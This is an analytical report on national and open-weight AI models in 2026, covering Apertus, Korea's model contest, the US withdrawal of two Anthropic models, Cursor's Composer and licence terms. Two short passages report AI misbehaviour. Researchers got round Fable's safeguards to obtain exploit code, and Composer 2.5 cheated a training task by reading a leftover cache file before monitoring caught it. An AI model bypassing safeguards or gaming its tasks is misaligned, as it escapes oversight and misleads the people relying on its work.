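P is the probability that the model gives to the correct token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 for most tokens and 0 for about one in fifty, which are skipped, and |G| is the number of tokens for which Gᵢ is 1. The model reads the skipped tokens but never learns to predict them, so when it reproduces a passage it has to guess at each gap and will probably diverge from the original. The gaps must fall in the same places every time the passage appears, or the model would eventually learn all of it, so the software decides whether to skip a token by a fixed calculation on the 50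 tokens before it.

To test the method, the team planted extracts from Project Gutenberg's old books in the training data, repeating some up to 128 times. They then gave the trained models the start of each extract and measured how much of the true continuation appeared, in order, in the output. The average score was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for books the team had not planted.

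Of 10,672 extracts, 22 scored 0.7 or more, and all came from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web holds many copies of these works with different line breaks, and a single extra line break changes the calculation of which tokens to skip. A token that the model skipped in one copy was therefore exposed in another. This means the method gives the least protection to the most widely copied texts, presumably including popular song lyrics.

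Hernández-Cano and colleagues published Apertus's weights, many intermediate checkpoints, the training code, the tests and the scripts that rebuild the training data, all under permissive licences. Apertus is therefore fully open source, and outsiders can check the claims about opt-outs.

### How Apertus compares with Llama and Qwen

The report compares the instruction-tuned models with American and Chinese ones of similar size. All scores are percentages.

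| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in English (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 60.9 | 72.4 | 79.1 |
| General knowledge in 15 languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 77.8 | 77.7 | 55.7 | 57.1 | 64.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 94.8 | 88.6 | 62.9 | 84.5 | 89.5 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 | 54.3 | 53.4 | 60.7 |
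| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 63.1 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

The larger Apertus model trails its rivals by a wide margin and scores lower than Llama on knowledge of Switzerland. The smaller one does better against its two rivals and outscores both on that subject, in a test that the Swiss team wrote. The models are weaker in mathematics partly because the team had not yet applied the reinforcement learning that other developers use for it.

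Hernández-Cano and colleagues also suspect they set the 70B model's learning rate too low. Before instruction tuning, the model scored 60.2 on Swiss knowledge, slightly below the 8B model's 62.1. Their schedule left no time to test other settings at full scale. A country that trains its first large model has to expect such mistakes, and training it again costs as much as the first attempt.

The case for Apertus is stronger in Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four official languages. Apertus 70B scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, when translating the Sursilvan variety into German. Llama 3.3 70B scored 28.0. Foreign companies have little commercial reason to serve Romansh speakers, who number in the tens of thousands.

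### Ticino's translator

The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino has to translate many confidential documents. Its staff may use online services such as DeepL, but must first anonymise anything sensitive by hand. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes an alternative, a fine-tuned Apertus 8B that runs in the canton's own data centre. Artificialy, a local company, trained the model in stages on increasingly selective language data, and then on human translations and feedback. About 100 employees were to try it first.

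In Artificialy's tests, Apertus 8B scored 90 per cent before fine-tuning and 94 per cent afterwards. Apertus 70B scored 92 per cent and Meta's Llama Scout 91.4, both apparently without fine-tuning. Scout is far larger, with 109 billion parameters, though it uses only 17 billion at a time. The results are good evidence that a small model trained for one job can match or beat a larger general one, but poor evidence for Apertus as a base model. Scout outscored Apertus 8B before fine-tuning, and the tests included no fine-tuned version of Scout, Qwen or Gemma. Artificialy was also testing its own product, and EPFL, which helped to build Apertus, does not explain what the percentages measure.

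The canton could also have kept its data confidential without a Swiss model. Artificialy's earlier version of the tool used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral that customers can run on their own machines. Rudi Belotti of the canton's computer centre said the published training data was an important reason for switching. Belotti believed that this data was free of copyright and that its owners had released it for AI training. In fact, most web pages are under copyright, and the Swiss team removed only those whose owners had opted out. Still, Belotti could in principle have checked the training data, which no customer of Meta or Mistral can do.

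### South Korea's contest and the from-scratch rule

South Korea launched a competition in June 2025 to find a national AI model. The aim was to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The science ministry picked five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to eliminate some at each stage and give the remaining teams computing power. The teams had to build their models from scratch and allow others to use them commercially.

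Developers borrow so much from one another that "from scratch" soon needed a definition. In January 2026 the head of another Korean start-up accused Upstage of deriving its model from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model, because the two models' normalisation weights looked similar. These weights keep the numbers inside a model at a steady scale. Developers usually start them all at one, so they can look similar in unrelated models. Upstage opened its training records and earlier checkpoints to inspection and stayed in the contest.

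The component of Naver Cloud's model that converted images into numbers used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver argued that the core language model was its own work. The ministry allowed teams to use published designs but required them to train the weights themselves from scratch, and it ruled that Naver's model did not qualify. Naver Cloud and NC AI were both eliminated that month.

The rule still permits considerable use of foreign work, as SK Telecom's entry shows. The company's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) credits DeepSeek for the model's attention mechanism, Google's Gemma for the idea behind its normalisation and the Chinese Kimi team for evidence on the number of attention heads. SK Telecom also used open models, some of them its own, to rewrite difficult texts into worked reasoning for pretraining and to generate answers for instruction tuning. A.X K1 was therefore trained partly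 on other models' output, though none of its weights came from them.

Apertus would pass the same test, though it also builds on other developers' work. It uses a tokeniser adapted from Mistral's. To train it to handle controversial topics, the Swiss team wrote a charter of 11 principles reflecting Swiss values and had Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, score draft answers on how well they followed it.

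The rule makes more sense as a test of skill than as a test of independence. A team that has trained all of its weights has shown that it can do so again. But Alibaba could not withdraw the component that Naver had downloaded, just as DeepSeek could not withdraw a published design, and opinions expressed in a foreign model's output can carry over to a new model through training text as well as through reused weights.

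### What it took to train A.X K1

SK Telecom built A.X K1 in about four months. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters on each token, and SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. At an estimated six operations per token for each parameter used, training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Apertus 70B took 6.7 × 10²⁴, over three times as many, because it uses all of its parameters on every token.

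SK Telecom planned to use 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for 75 days and expected each to sustain 384 trillion operations a second. At first each reached only 95 trillion, because the chips spent too much time exchanging data. Changing how the software divided the model among them raised this to 261 trillion, and further work brought it to 302 trillion. That was a fifth below the plan, so the company moved to 1,536 chips after several days and finished pretraining in about 73 days.

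CNAS lists the budget as undisclosed and notes that SK Telecom obtained the chips itself. A.X K1's pretraining run took at most 2.7 million chip-hours. 안 (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* that the ministry valued six months' use of about 1,000 newer Nvidia B200 chips at 40 billion won in August 2026. At that price, about $6.80 per chip-hour, the run would have cost at most roughly $18 million, excluding staff, data, trial runs and later training.

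SK Telecom released the weights of A.X K1 under the Apache 2.0 licence and reported a distinctive advantage on Korean-language tests, but its own results are more mixed. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, A.X K1 scored 86.9 on a Korean version of a hard mathematics competition, ahead of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (78.1) and GLM-4.6 (75.9). But it came first outright on only one of five tests of Korean knowledge and language. On KoBALT, which tests advanced Korean linguistics, it scored 48.8, while the Chinese models scored 59.7 and 59.2. With reasoning switched off, it lost to both of them on all four Korean knowledge tests. SK Telecom attributes the weaker results mainly to a smaller computing budget, which may well be right. Still, a ministry that only wanted a model with good Korean could have downloaded one of the Chinese models.

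### The contest in late 2026

A start-up called Motif Technologies took one of the vacant places, and the ministry assessed the four remaining teams again in August. Motif had the best score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used set of benchmarks (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry called Motif's model the best from any country outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*), but Motif was still eliminated. It objected and asked for the detailed results, and the ministry then published the marks (최, 안 and 서, 2026, *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*).

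| Team | Intelligence Index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Only 25 of the 40 benchmark points came from the index, so Motif's 12-point lead over SK Telecom on the index was worth about three points in the contest. Motif scored five points lower than SK Telecom on users' ratings. The ministry said Motif's model was less usable, and praised SK Telecom for large commercial deployments and Upstage for its work with a web portal and a Korean chipmaker. As a customer, the government cared more about whether people would use the model than about its rank on a global benchmark.

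The contest's original target soon looked unattainable. In September the ministry was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation at all, and in October it announced a second programme, worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), to build a frontier model that can compete with the best Chinese open models. The programme is meant to make Korea more independent in AI, but Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won, more than four-fifths of the budget, will buy 10,000 chips from the American company Nvidia.

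The older contest continues, with more emphasis on industrial uses. As of October its third stage was under way, and the ministry expected to choose two finalists in February 2027, a month before the frontier programme begins. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the country needs both projects, because companies and public bodies would probably prefer a successful frontier model. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon replies that the two serve different needs, and that the frontier model is meant for problems such as cyberattacks.

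### Whether such models are worth their cost

The case against training from scratch is mostly about cost. The main run of Apertus 70B took about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime, which would cost about $41 million at the Korean price. Singapore's continued pretraining of two Nemotron models took about 9,600 chip-hours, roughly a six-hundredth as much. For most purposes, Apertus is also weaker than Llama or Qwen, which Switzerland could have used for free.

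CNAS replies that a model behind the frontier can still be useful, citing Ticino's translator. This is a sound argument for small models, but it applies equally to small foreign ones. It justifies the cost of pretraining a domestic model only where foreign models fall short, as they do in Romansh, or where the buyer insists on knowing the training data. More buyers may insist on this as the European Union's copyright and transparency rules take effect.

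Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, raises a different objection to modest models, arguing that small models alone cannot close the gap with the big foreign companies (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). That is probably true, so a country that wants to rival those companies has to keep paying for larger models, but one that wants a dependable translator can stop much sooner.

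The best argument for public spending on these models may be that others can use them, as Singapore did when it adapted Apertus. The releases also make the supply of open models less dependent on the plans of a few companies. But how useful a model is to others depends partly on its size. A.X K1 takes up about a terabyte and needs a cluster of expensive chips, and its successor, A.X K2, is larger, with 688 billion parameters. Apertus 8B fits on a single graphics card, so a canton, a hospital or a small firm can afford to run and retrain it.

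## Firms after the June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Few firms outside the AI industry would pretrain their own model. Most rent one through an API, so they can lose access if the provider withdraws the model or the provider's government orders it to. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models for nearly three weeks, and analysts predicted that firms would turn to open-weight models. Firms were already doing so, mainly to save money, although most of the available figures measure how much open models are used, not how much they are retrained. Cursor, which makes programming tools, retrained an open model on a large scale and has published an account of how it did so.

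### The order of 12 June and its reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work on software security. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people used the models, so it cut off all users.

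American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's employees, as Gordon noted in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026). Firms that bought the models through a cloud company also lost access. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", but the other Claude models stayed available.

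A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such "is-informed" letters to chipmakers about particular customers in China. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, and it is not obvious how the act's wording covers a general-purpose chatbot.

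The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit. Anthropic produced this evidence in its own defence, but it points to a limit on what such an order can do. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so a US order could not have taken these abilities away from anyone who had downloaded them.

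On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, and later to the cloud platforms. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. These included giving government testers earlier access to its most capable models. In the same weeks the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

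Anthropic returned Fable to customers with a newly trained classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging and sent them to the older Opus 4.8. A firm that had tested Fable on its own code in the second week of June would have had to test it again in July.

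### Predictions and measured changes

Anthropic withdrew Fable after three days on sale, so few customers can have built much on it, and those who had could go back to an older Claude model. The withdrawal was therefore a mild test of how losing a supplier harms a firm. Afterwards, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check the nationality of people using AI.

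Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Gordon that companies and governments would "definitely be exploring" models from outside the United States, including Chinese open ones. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research expected the order to increase the use of Chinese open models. Within days, Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 with a pointed remark about models that a handful of rules can withdraw. Its shares rose by more than 30 per cent on the Monday, but fell by 40 per cent in two days a month later, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Japan, however, suggested that it might turn to another closed American provider, OpenAI, for help with its cyber defences.

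Usage data are harder to connect to the order. The order came on a Friday, and that week the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers reach hundreds of models through one interface, were already Chinese. By mid-July the top five were all Chinese, according to Gordon (2026) in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, and in one July week Chinese models handled 57 per cent of the tokens that US firms used on OpenRouter. On a similar gateway run by the web-hosting company Vercel, open-weight models' share of traffic rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026, according to Gillin (2026) in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*.

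Vercel's increase is very large, but it is measured between two points eight months apart, so we can't tell how much of it came after 12 June. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also appeared in that period, and either could have drawn customers even without the Commerce Department's order. The firms that have explained their choices mostly cite cost. Coinbase's chief executive said in June that the company had halved its AI spending by moving employees to Kimi and GLM models. DoorDash gives Kimi its "lower-level" coding work and reports better quality at lower cost. Airbnb was using Alibaba's Qwen for customer service in 2025, well before the order. The withdrawal may have sped up a change that was already under way, but no published figure isolates its effect.

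### What the usage figures and surveys cover

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) states that three providers account for about 88 per cent of US enterprises' use of AI APIs in production, which seems to contradict the evidence above. This widely repeated figure is an estimate from a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the article, works at Reflection, a developer of open models, and uses the figure to argue that closed providers have too much power.

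The figures can all be roughly right because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Date | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% from three providers | US enterprises' use of model APIs in production | 2025 | Models that firms run on their own machines |
| 57% Chinese | Tokens used by US firms on OpenRouter | One week in July 2026 | Direct contracts with developers; firms' own machines |
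| 56% open-weight | Tokens passing through Vercel's gateway | August 2026 | Direct contracts with developers; firms' own machines |
| 82% build customised AI | Employed people answering a survey | May–June 2025 | Whether they changed any model's weights |

People who use a gateway like to shop around, so they probably try cheap models more readily than a bank with an annual contract does. Token counts also overstate cheap models' share of spending. If the Chinese models in OpenRouter's 57 per cent all cost $4.40 per million tokens, the price of GLM-5.2's output, and the other 43 per cent went to Fable at $50, the Chinese models would receive only about 10 per cent of the money. Most American models cost less than Fable, so the true share was surely higher, but models with most of the tokens can easily receive less than half of the money. Some Chinese developers also keep their best models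 closed, so the Chinese share is not quite the same as the open-weight share.

None of the three usage figures measures how many firms adapt the models. The best-known source on that is *The State of Sovereign AI* (Gerosa, Hermansen and colleagues, 2025), a Linux Foundation survey of 233 people. Among the 206 who answered as employees, 82 per cent said their organisation was developing customised AI, and the share rose to 92 per cent in organisations with more than 1,000 staff. The question did not ask about model weights, so a firm that connects ChatGPT to its own documents could fairly answer yes. Respondents are also likely to be keener on open software than the average manager.

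A later question gives a closer estimate of how many organisations adapt large language models. Of 154 respondents whose organisations were building customised systems, 47 per cent said they used Hugging Face's Transformers, a software library for running and training downloaded models. This is still an upper estimate, because some of them may use the library only for small models that sort emails.

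The same 154 people could choose up to three reasons for building their own systems. The most common was control over AI capabilities and intellectual property (57 per cent), ahead of needs that ready-made products do not meet (49 per cent) and security or sovereignty requirements (41 per cent). Only 24 per cent chose reducing dependence on outside providers, the lowest of the seven reasons. This fits poorly with the explanation given after the withdrawal, that fear of a cut-off drives firms to open weights. However, the survey took place a year before the order, and a respondent worried about losing a supplier might well have chosen "control" instead.

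### How Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5

Cursor makes a code editor in which an AI agent can search a project, change files and run programs. It long relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell rival coding tools. In March 2026 it launched its own coding model, Composer 2, and within hours a developer found that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed this after users pressed it for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduces.

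Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then explained how the company had compared candidate base models. It tested their coding knowledge, their ability to track a program's changing state, and how well they predicted the text of Cursor's own code. It also considered how efficiently they would run. Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters on each token, came out best. The investor Tunguz explains the choice more simply by the models' ages, since Kimi K2.5 was eight weeks old and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was eight months old. The two explanations may be much the same, because the field is moving so fast that a newer model is likely to be better.

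Cursor used "base model" in the loose sense. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* lists published weights for the finished model but no separate weights from before instruction tuning. Even a firm planning extensive continued pretraining therefore did without a base checkpoint, as AI Singapore had with Llama.

#### The training

The first stage was continued pretraining, mostly on code. Cursor did most of this training on passages of 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 and briefly fine-tuned the model on selected coding tasks. To check that this was worth paying for, the company ran a smaller experiment in which it gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards in reinforcement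 learning.

Reinforcement learning came next, in copies of the environment that Cursor's customers use. Cursor updated all the weights and did not use low-rank adapters. It rewarded more than correct code, and subtracted points for such habits as writing a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. It also charged the model for effort, with a penalty of

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)],

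where x is a weighted count of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Each further unit of effort adds (1 + kx)^(−q) to the penalty. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, to pick easy numbers, the first unit costs 1 and the hundredth costs 0.1. The model therefore learns to hurry over a small fix, where users notice every delay, and to keep working on a hard one. A customer of Google's supervised tuning for Gemini has no way to introduce such a rule.

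Cursor's vice-president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from Kimi and the rest from Cursor's own training. By that estimate, Cursor used about three times as much computation as had gone into Kimi, whereas AI Singapore had added only a small fraction to Llama's. These shares are weak evidence of where the model's skill came from, though, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation relative to what it teaches.

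#### The results

Cursor tested the models on CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' work, and on two public benchmarks. Scores are percentages.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5, as tested by Cursor | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, as reported by its developer | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4, as tested by Cursor | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

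Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi on CursorBench, which put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and close to GPT-5.4. The gain was 11 points on Terminal-Bench, using the developer's figure for Kimi, and less than one point on SWE-bench Multilingual. Kimi may have scored poorly in Cursor's tests partly because it had never used Cursor's tools, which Composer spent much of its training learning to use. CursorBench also favours Composer because Cursor chose the base model and tracked its training by how well the model predicted Cursor's own code. The gain still matters to a firm whose customers work inside Cursor all day, but these results suggest that Cursor improved the model much more for its own product than for programming in general.

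#### Attribution and the licence

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence, a kind of licence it introduced with Kimi K2 in July 2025. The modified licence adds one condition to the usual terms. Any commercial product that uses the model or anything derived from it, and has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 in its interface (quoted in Willison, 2026).

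Cursor had just over a million daily users, far below the first threshold. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that in April SpaceX secured the right to buy the company for $60 billion, so Cursor was very probably above the second. Yet its users had to find out for themselves that it used Kimi. Moonshot did not complain, and said that Cursor accessed the model through Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models, under an authorised commercial partnership. The terms of that partnership are private and may have replaced the display requirement. If so, the public licence mainly gave large users a reason to negotiate.

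### What Cursor has done since

In May Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi checkpoint with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a new training method for mistakes that a single final score can't locate. When the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the software inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and records how the model's probabilities change. The software then trains the model to give those probabilities without the reminder. This method resembles the distillation that AI Singapore used with Nemotron, except that the teacher is the same model with the reminder added.

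The additional training also taught the model to cheat. In one exercise Cursor deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to write it again. The model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. Cursor caught this with automated monitoring, which firms also have to provide when they do their own training.

Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 79.8 per cent on SWE-bench Multilingual and 69.3 on Terminal-Bench, within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 on both. Build Fast with AI describes a Cursor chart in which Cursor accounts for 85 per cent of the training computation and Kimi for 15 per cent. If the base model took the same amount of computation for Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, Cursor nearly doubled the computation it used for its own training between the two.

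Cursor was already preparing to stop building on open-weight models. In the May announcement, it said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total computation. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* introduces the first model the two trained together, which is built on a newly pretrained model rather than Kimi. Cursor says the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data recording how developers and agents work on code. Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August, two days after the release of Grok 4.6.

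Kimi had given Cursor a competitive model when Cursor lacked the computing power to pretrain one. It remained useful after OpenAI gave notice later in August that it would stop supplying Cursor, because nobody could withdraw Composer 2.5 in the same way. The model was still in service on 5 November, when outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) recorded a fault in it. Cursor's customers lack this protection because they can use Composer only through Cursor. AI Singapore publishes the models it builds on other people's weights, but a firm that competes on the quality of its model has good reason not to.

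Cursor also shared its weights with Fireworks, whose machines in the United States and Europe generated the model's attempts during training. Cursor sent Fireworks each update to the weights. Each step changed them so little that the update to a trillion-parameter model compressed to a few gigabytes. In November, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traced an attack on its systems to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and Fireworks had exposed. Although open weights freed Cursor from one kind of supplier, it still had to trust another with access to its systems.

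### When running an adapted model becomes cheaper

Cursor had unusual reasons to train a model, since code is its whole business. For an ordinary firm the decision depends more on cost, and the cost depends on volume. Renting a machine costs the same as paying an API by the token when the monthly volume is

V = (H + S) / p,

where V is in millions of output tokens, H is the monthly rent of the hardware, S is the monthly cost of staff and retraining, and p is the API's price per million output tokens.

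The API prices below are from Gordon in July 2026. The other figures are assumptions. A chip costs $6.80 an hour, about what South Korea's science ministry estimated for Nvidia's B200 in August, and runs for 720 hours a month. Part of an engineer's time costs $15,000 a month and retraining costs $60,000 a year, so S is $20,000 a month. A large adapted model, about the size of Kimi K2.5, needs an eight-chip machine ($39,168 a month) and produces 5,000 tokens a second. A small one with 8 billion parameters needs one chip ($4,896 a month) and produces 10,000 tokens a second.

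| Alternative | Price per million output tokens | Break-even per month, large adapted model | Break-even per month, small adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | 1.2 billion tokens | 0.5 billion |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | 3.9 billion | 1.7 billion |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 22 billion (two machines) | 5.7 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.87 | Never | 34 billion (two chips) |

If a typical reply is 1,000 tokens long, the large model becomes cheaper than Fable at about 39,000 replies a day. A big customer-service operation might reach that volume, but a law firm would not. The comparison with Fable also favors the large model, because a firm whose work suits an adapted model could probably have used something cheaper than Fable.

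The last two rows matter more because they compare the large machine with hosting. Even at full load, renting the machine costs about $3 per million tokens, so it can never be cheaper than a hosted open model that sells for $0.87. Most of the saving comes from switching to an open model, which a firm can do through a hosting company without owning or retraining anything. Adapting a large model is worthwhile only if the adapted model does the firm's work better than the cheap hosted ones, or if the data can't leave the firm's premises. A small adapted model is easier to justify if it is good enough.

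The results are sensitive to the assumptions. Doubling the large machine's output to 10,000 tokens a second would halve the rent per token and bring the break-even with GLM-5.2 down to 13 billion. Specialists may well do better than that. Cursor sells Composer 2.5's output for $2.50 per million tokens, less than the rent in this example, so it gets more from its chips, pays less for them, or loses money. APIs also charge for the text that customers send, which the table leaves out, so a firm that feeds long documents to an expensive model would break even sooner.

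Gordon put the price of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at $3.48 in June, four times the July figure. At the June price, the small adapted model would have broken even at about 7 billion tokens a month, compared with 34 billion at the July price. Within weeks, a firm that had signed a year's lease based on the June price would have needed almost five times as many tokens a month to break even.

A firm that mainly fears another withdrawal like the one on 12 June has a cheaper option than buying machines. It can test an open-weight model on its own work in advance, keep a copy of the weights and any adapter, and arrange for a hosting company to run them when needed. If that company fails or raises its prices, another can load the same files. Airbnb already runs its Chinese models through American hosts. A firm outside the United States would do better to choose a host that is also outside the country, since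 an American host might receive a similar letter.

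## Thinking Machines, Nvidia and Amazon release models meant to be customised

Most firms that have explained a move to open-weight models in 2026 chose Chinese ones. Three American companies now compete for those customers. Nvidia began publishing its Nemotron 3 family in December 2025, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in July 2026, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. All three present their models as meant to be adapted. Each also sells a product that users of free weights tend to need, so it has a commercial reason to find out what those users want.

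### What they publish and what they keep

SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026) describes Inkling, which is free to download, as the first model that Thinking Machines trained entirely from scratch. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters on each token, and it was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. By the six-operations rule, training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than five times as many as A.X K1. At a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, that would take 7.7 million chip-hours and cost about $52 million at the South Korean ministry's price for chip time.

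Thinking Machines released Inkling under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but has been less open about how it made the model. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found that the model card, which describes the model and its tests, was much shorter than those American labs usually publish. The document on training data was even shorter and had "almost nothing of interest in it". Inkling is therefore no better than Llama for a buyer who has to account for the training data.

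The company also offers Inkling-Small, which uses 12 billion of its 276 billion parameters at a time. Techzine's *Thinking Machines Lab releases Inkling, an open-weights model* lists lower cost and shorter delays as its advantages. The model is still large, taking up 552 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Nvidia has promised to publish more. In its December 2025 white paper on Nemotron 3, the company committed to releasing the weights, training software, recipes and all the data it has the right to redistribute. The three models, Nano, Super and Ultra, have 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters. AI Singapore started from the base checkpoints of the two smaller models, so those at least are public. Outsiders still can't rebuild the models exactly if some of the data belongs to someone else.

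Nvidia has written more than one licence for its open models. Its Open Model License Agreement sets conditions on derivative models as well as the originals. Its Open Model Agreement covers checkpoints and learnt weights along with software. A ministry's lawyers therefore have to check which licence applies to the model they want, which they would not have to do for a model released under Apache 2.0.

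Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters on each token and handles only text. TrustList's *Ergo launch* lists three downloads, which store the weights at different precisions and range from 626 gigabytes to 2.22 terabytes. None of them appears to be the base checkpoint. Amazon does have one, because *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model* (Paul, 2026) reports that the company compared the base model's efficiency with Kimi K2 Base's.

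Amazon also wrote its own licence, which *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains. Users may fine-tune, alter, redistribute and sell the model if they pass on the licence and obey a list of prohibited uses. A company that hosts Ergo for others needs a separate contract once its total revenue, including that of its affiliates, reaches $20 million in twelve months, but a firm that only uses Ergo inside its own product does not. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 puts its extra condition on successful products rather than rival hosts. Cursor would probably have needed neither a special deal nor a label to build Composer on Ergo.

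Other terms matter more to cautious buyers. Amazon requires human oversight where Ergo helps to decide on credit, medical care, employment or legal matters. It has not designed or tested the model for uses that European law classes as high-risk, such as choosing between job applicants. The licence also forbids users to reconstruct the training data, which suggests that Amazon has not published it. The licence has no rule on whether Ergo's outputs may be used to train other models, so a firm that plans to distil it should ask Amazon first.

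Mistral Large 4 is the closest European comparison. The Next Web reported in October that Mistral, a French company, had released the trillion-parameter model's weights. In the table, a dash means only that the detail is missing. The last row gives results from a test that Amazon built from its own software work.

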